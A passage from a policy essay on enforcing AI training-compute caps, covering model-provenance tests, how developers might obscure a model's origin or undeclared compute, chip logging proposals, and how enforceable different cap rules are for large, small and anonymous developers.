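The bias test still linked CodeLlama to its base after the direct comparison had failed, though not by a wide margin. CodeLlama's 500 billion tokens were about a quarter of what Meta used to pre-train Llama 2, which is below the EU's one-third threshold. Cursor used three times the base model's compute for Composer 2, far more than for any model in the table, which includes no model above 7 billion parameters. Composer 2 might still be easier to trace than its compute suggests, because much of that compute went into reinforcement learning. Bin Adil and Aamir cite earlier work in which fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback barely changed the direction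 of a model's weights.

A regulator could estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model, but only if it already had all the parents on file. A merged model's weights are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir can solve for the proportions by comparing samples of the weights. The creator of Monarch-7B published its recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three models, and Bin Adil and Aamir's method recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. With that information, a regulator could count a shared ancestor's training only once. But when they supplied a model's grandparents and left out its true parent, the method divided the shares among the wrong models.

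Enlarging the network hides a model's origins better. SOLAR-10.7B's developer extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and the tool found no match because it compares models layer by layer. A better tool might align the layers first. For now, the tool misses the kind of continuation for which it makes most sense to count the base model's compute in full.

A developer can also shuffle or rotate the weights so that the model gives the same answers but its weights no longer line up with the original's. This defeats three of the tool's four signals. The fourth relies on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Shuffling leaves these values unchanged. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same quantities in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* and report that related models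 stayed recognisable after instruction tuning, removal of some weights, storage in fewer bits and changes related to distillation. Comparing weights cannot detect that B trained a new model from random numbers on A's outputs, because the two models share no weights.

### Testing a model through its answers

Cursor sells access to Composer only in its own products, so an outsider can send it prompts but can't inspect its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) designed a test for this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They send the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, then count how often the possible parent and each control produce the same next token as the suspect. If the possible parent agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does, they conclude that the suspect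 descends from it.

In trials with more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, Nikolić and colleagues found 80% to 90% of the real links between models, and 90% to 95% of the links they reported were real. They assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin, and they warn that heavy fine-tuning can cause missed links. Another prompt-based method, *RAFP* (2025), still identified Llama 2 7B every time after three successive rounds of fine-tuning.

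A method that gets one in every ten or twenty accusations wrong is too unreliable to justify a fine, but it's accurate enough for deciding whose weights to request. The regulator could then run the stronger tests on those weights.

One argument for resetting the ledger was that records of where open resources came from are unreliable. The records are still unreliable, but the provenance tests weaken the argument when the base model is public and the further training was moderate. The tests do not show how much compute was used.

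### How much compute someone added

Regulators can learn little from finished weights about how long a model was trained. In the table above, Meditron had 27 times as much further training as WizardMath, yet both scored 1.000 in the direct comparison. Estimates based on benchmark scores are also too imprecise. If A used 9×10^24 FLOP and B added 10^24, an estimate that is off by the usual factor of 2.2 could put the total anywhere from 4.5×10^24 to 2.2×10^25, a range too wide to detect B's contribution.

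Regulators therefore depend on what B declares and on records of the chips. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues distinguish developers who understate a run's compute from those who don't report the run at all.

One proposal for declared runs is to compare several estimates of the same total. The developer would already supply two, and the regulator could add a third from the electricity used. A mismatch of more than tenfold would be evidence of a breach. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and because the developer supplies the inputs for all of them, one who lied carefully could make them agree.

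Cloud companies' billing records can provide independent evidence of which chips a customer used and for how long. Multiplying the chips' speed by the hours and an assumed efficiency gives an upper bound on the customer's training compute. For a continuation, this bound can be very loose. For example, Prime Intellect's chips could have performed about ten times as many operations as estimated from its token counts for INTELLECT-3. A developer can also split the work among several cloud companies or use its own data centre. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so EU regulators would need other governments' help. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud company for records to prove that they complied.

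To find undeclared runs, governments could require cloud companies to identify large customers, much as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, included a basic version of this requirement for foreign customers. Governments could also map large clusters using company announcements, chip sellers' reports, satellite images and power use.

These methods work better for large pre-training runs than for continued training. The US order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. With only 1,000 H100s running at full speed, B could perform the 10^24 FLOP it has left under transfer in about 12 days.

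MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would bring such clusters under inspection, but governments would first have to find them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes finding them through sales records, compulsory reports, power monitoring, intelligence agencies and inspections on demand, and tracking new chips from the few companies that make them. It also relies on whistleblowers, whom EU law already protects when they report breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers may be the best source of evidence about a continuation, since an engineer at B knows which weights the company downloaded and roughly how long it trained them.

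### Watching a run from its first step

A model's origins and the compute added later are easiest to check while training is under way. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which AI chips would log their activity and inspectors would regularly examine the logs. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could collect unmonitored ones.

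The logs would include occasional snapshots of the weights in a chip's memory. The developer would record each run's data, settings and checkpoints, and would have to show which run produced a given snapshot. Inspectors could repeat a short stretch of the training to check whether they got the same weights.

This chain of evidence needs a verified beginning. Otherwise B could present A's finished model as its own first checkpoint and truthfully report everything after it. B would therefore have to show that the run began from either random numbers or weights it had declared. Inspectors can easily check declared weights by comparing B's first checkpoint, number by number, with A's published file, which is the same for everyone. For a random start, B could hand over the seed, the number from which software generates the starting values, and inspectors could generate them again. If B had really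 started from A's model and invented the seed afterwards, repeating the first stretch of training from those values wouldn't produce B's next checkpoint.

Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for such a system wasn't available yet, and that building it would take a joint effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers. The bias test from Li and colleagues could supply one part without new chips. It matched four small models, each trained on about 10 billion tokens, to their random starting weights, and found no match when the researchers paired models with the wrong starting weights. A regulator could ask B to deposit its seed before training, then run the test on the finished model. The margin is thin, though, because the highest p-value for a correct pair was 0.003 and the lowest for a wrong pair was 0.035, with the threshold for a match at 0.01.

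### What each rule would require

| Rule | Starting weights | Compute to measure | Other facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run cap (reset) | not needed | this run | where the run began and ended |
| Per-lineage cap (transfer) | the exact version | this run | the total from every earlier trainer |
| Freeze with a fixed allowance | whether someone had published them | this continuation | earlier continuations, if they share the allowance |
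| Freeze with a share of the base | which base model | this continuation | the base model's total |
| Per-developer cap | not needed | all the firm's training in the period | which firms count as one developer |

Transferring the ledger requires regulators to identify the exact model version, which is what the tests do worst. With a fixed allowance that applies to each firm separately, regulators need to determine only whether B started from published weights, which current tools can usually do for well-known base models.

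Under both rules, B benefits from claiming that it trained from scratch. A benchmark estimate isn't useful for measuring the compute B added, but it can help test this claim. If B's chips performed 10^24 FLOP in total and its model scores as well as one that took 10^25, an average error of a factor of 2.2 probably doesn't explain the gap. Distillation or unusually good methods might explain it, so the regulator would have to ask B for its first checkpoint.

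### Large companies, small firms and anonymous groups

A company of Cursor's size is the easiest to check because it rents thousands of chips from suppliers that keep records, employs people who might talk, and publishes technical reports. Cursor itself disclosed its base model and its own share of the compute. For such a company, a regulator with access to cloud records could probably establish the model's origin with confidence and estimate the added compute to within a factor of a few. That is precise enough to tell that Composer 2's 9×10^24 FLOP exceeds an allowance of 10^23, but not to tell whether a firm that claims to have used 9×10^23 of its remaining 10^24 FLOP has stayed within its limit. A per-developer cap suits these records better, since a bill covers everything the customer ran.

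Regulators would often learn the origin of a small firm's model only after release and have to rely on the firm's own report of the compute it added. A firm that rents a few hundred chips from two or three cloud companies, perhaps abroad, would fall below most proposed reporting thresholds. An allowance of 10^23 is harder still to enforce, because the firm could use it up on a cluster too small to require registration even under MIRI's treaty.

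If an anonymous group publishes its model, the regulator can test the weights without anyone's cooperation. A model-sharing site could also test every upload. Horwitz and colleagues found that Hugging Face gained more than 100,000 models a month in early 2025. At two minutes per test, five computers running constantly could check them all. But with a false-positive rate of 1%, the site would wrongly flag up to 1,000 models a month, so it would do better to test only the large ones.

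The group's compute is harder to trace. Networks that pay contributors need some record of their work, as Covenant AI's did, but a group that uses its own chips or rents them under several names leaves no total for a regulator to find. Decentralised runs are already large enough to exceed MIRI's allowance. A regulator can't apply a per-developer cap without knowing who the developer is, or a per-run cap without knowing how much compute the run used. Under transfer, the regulator could at least start from the base model's total and assume a high figure for the unknown addition. That estimate wouldn't affect the group itself, but it would count against the next identifiable firm that wanted to build on the group's model.
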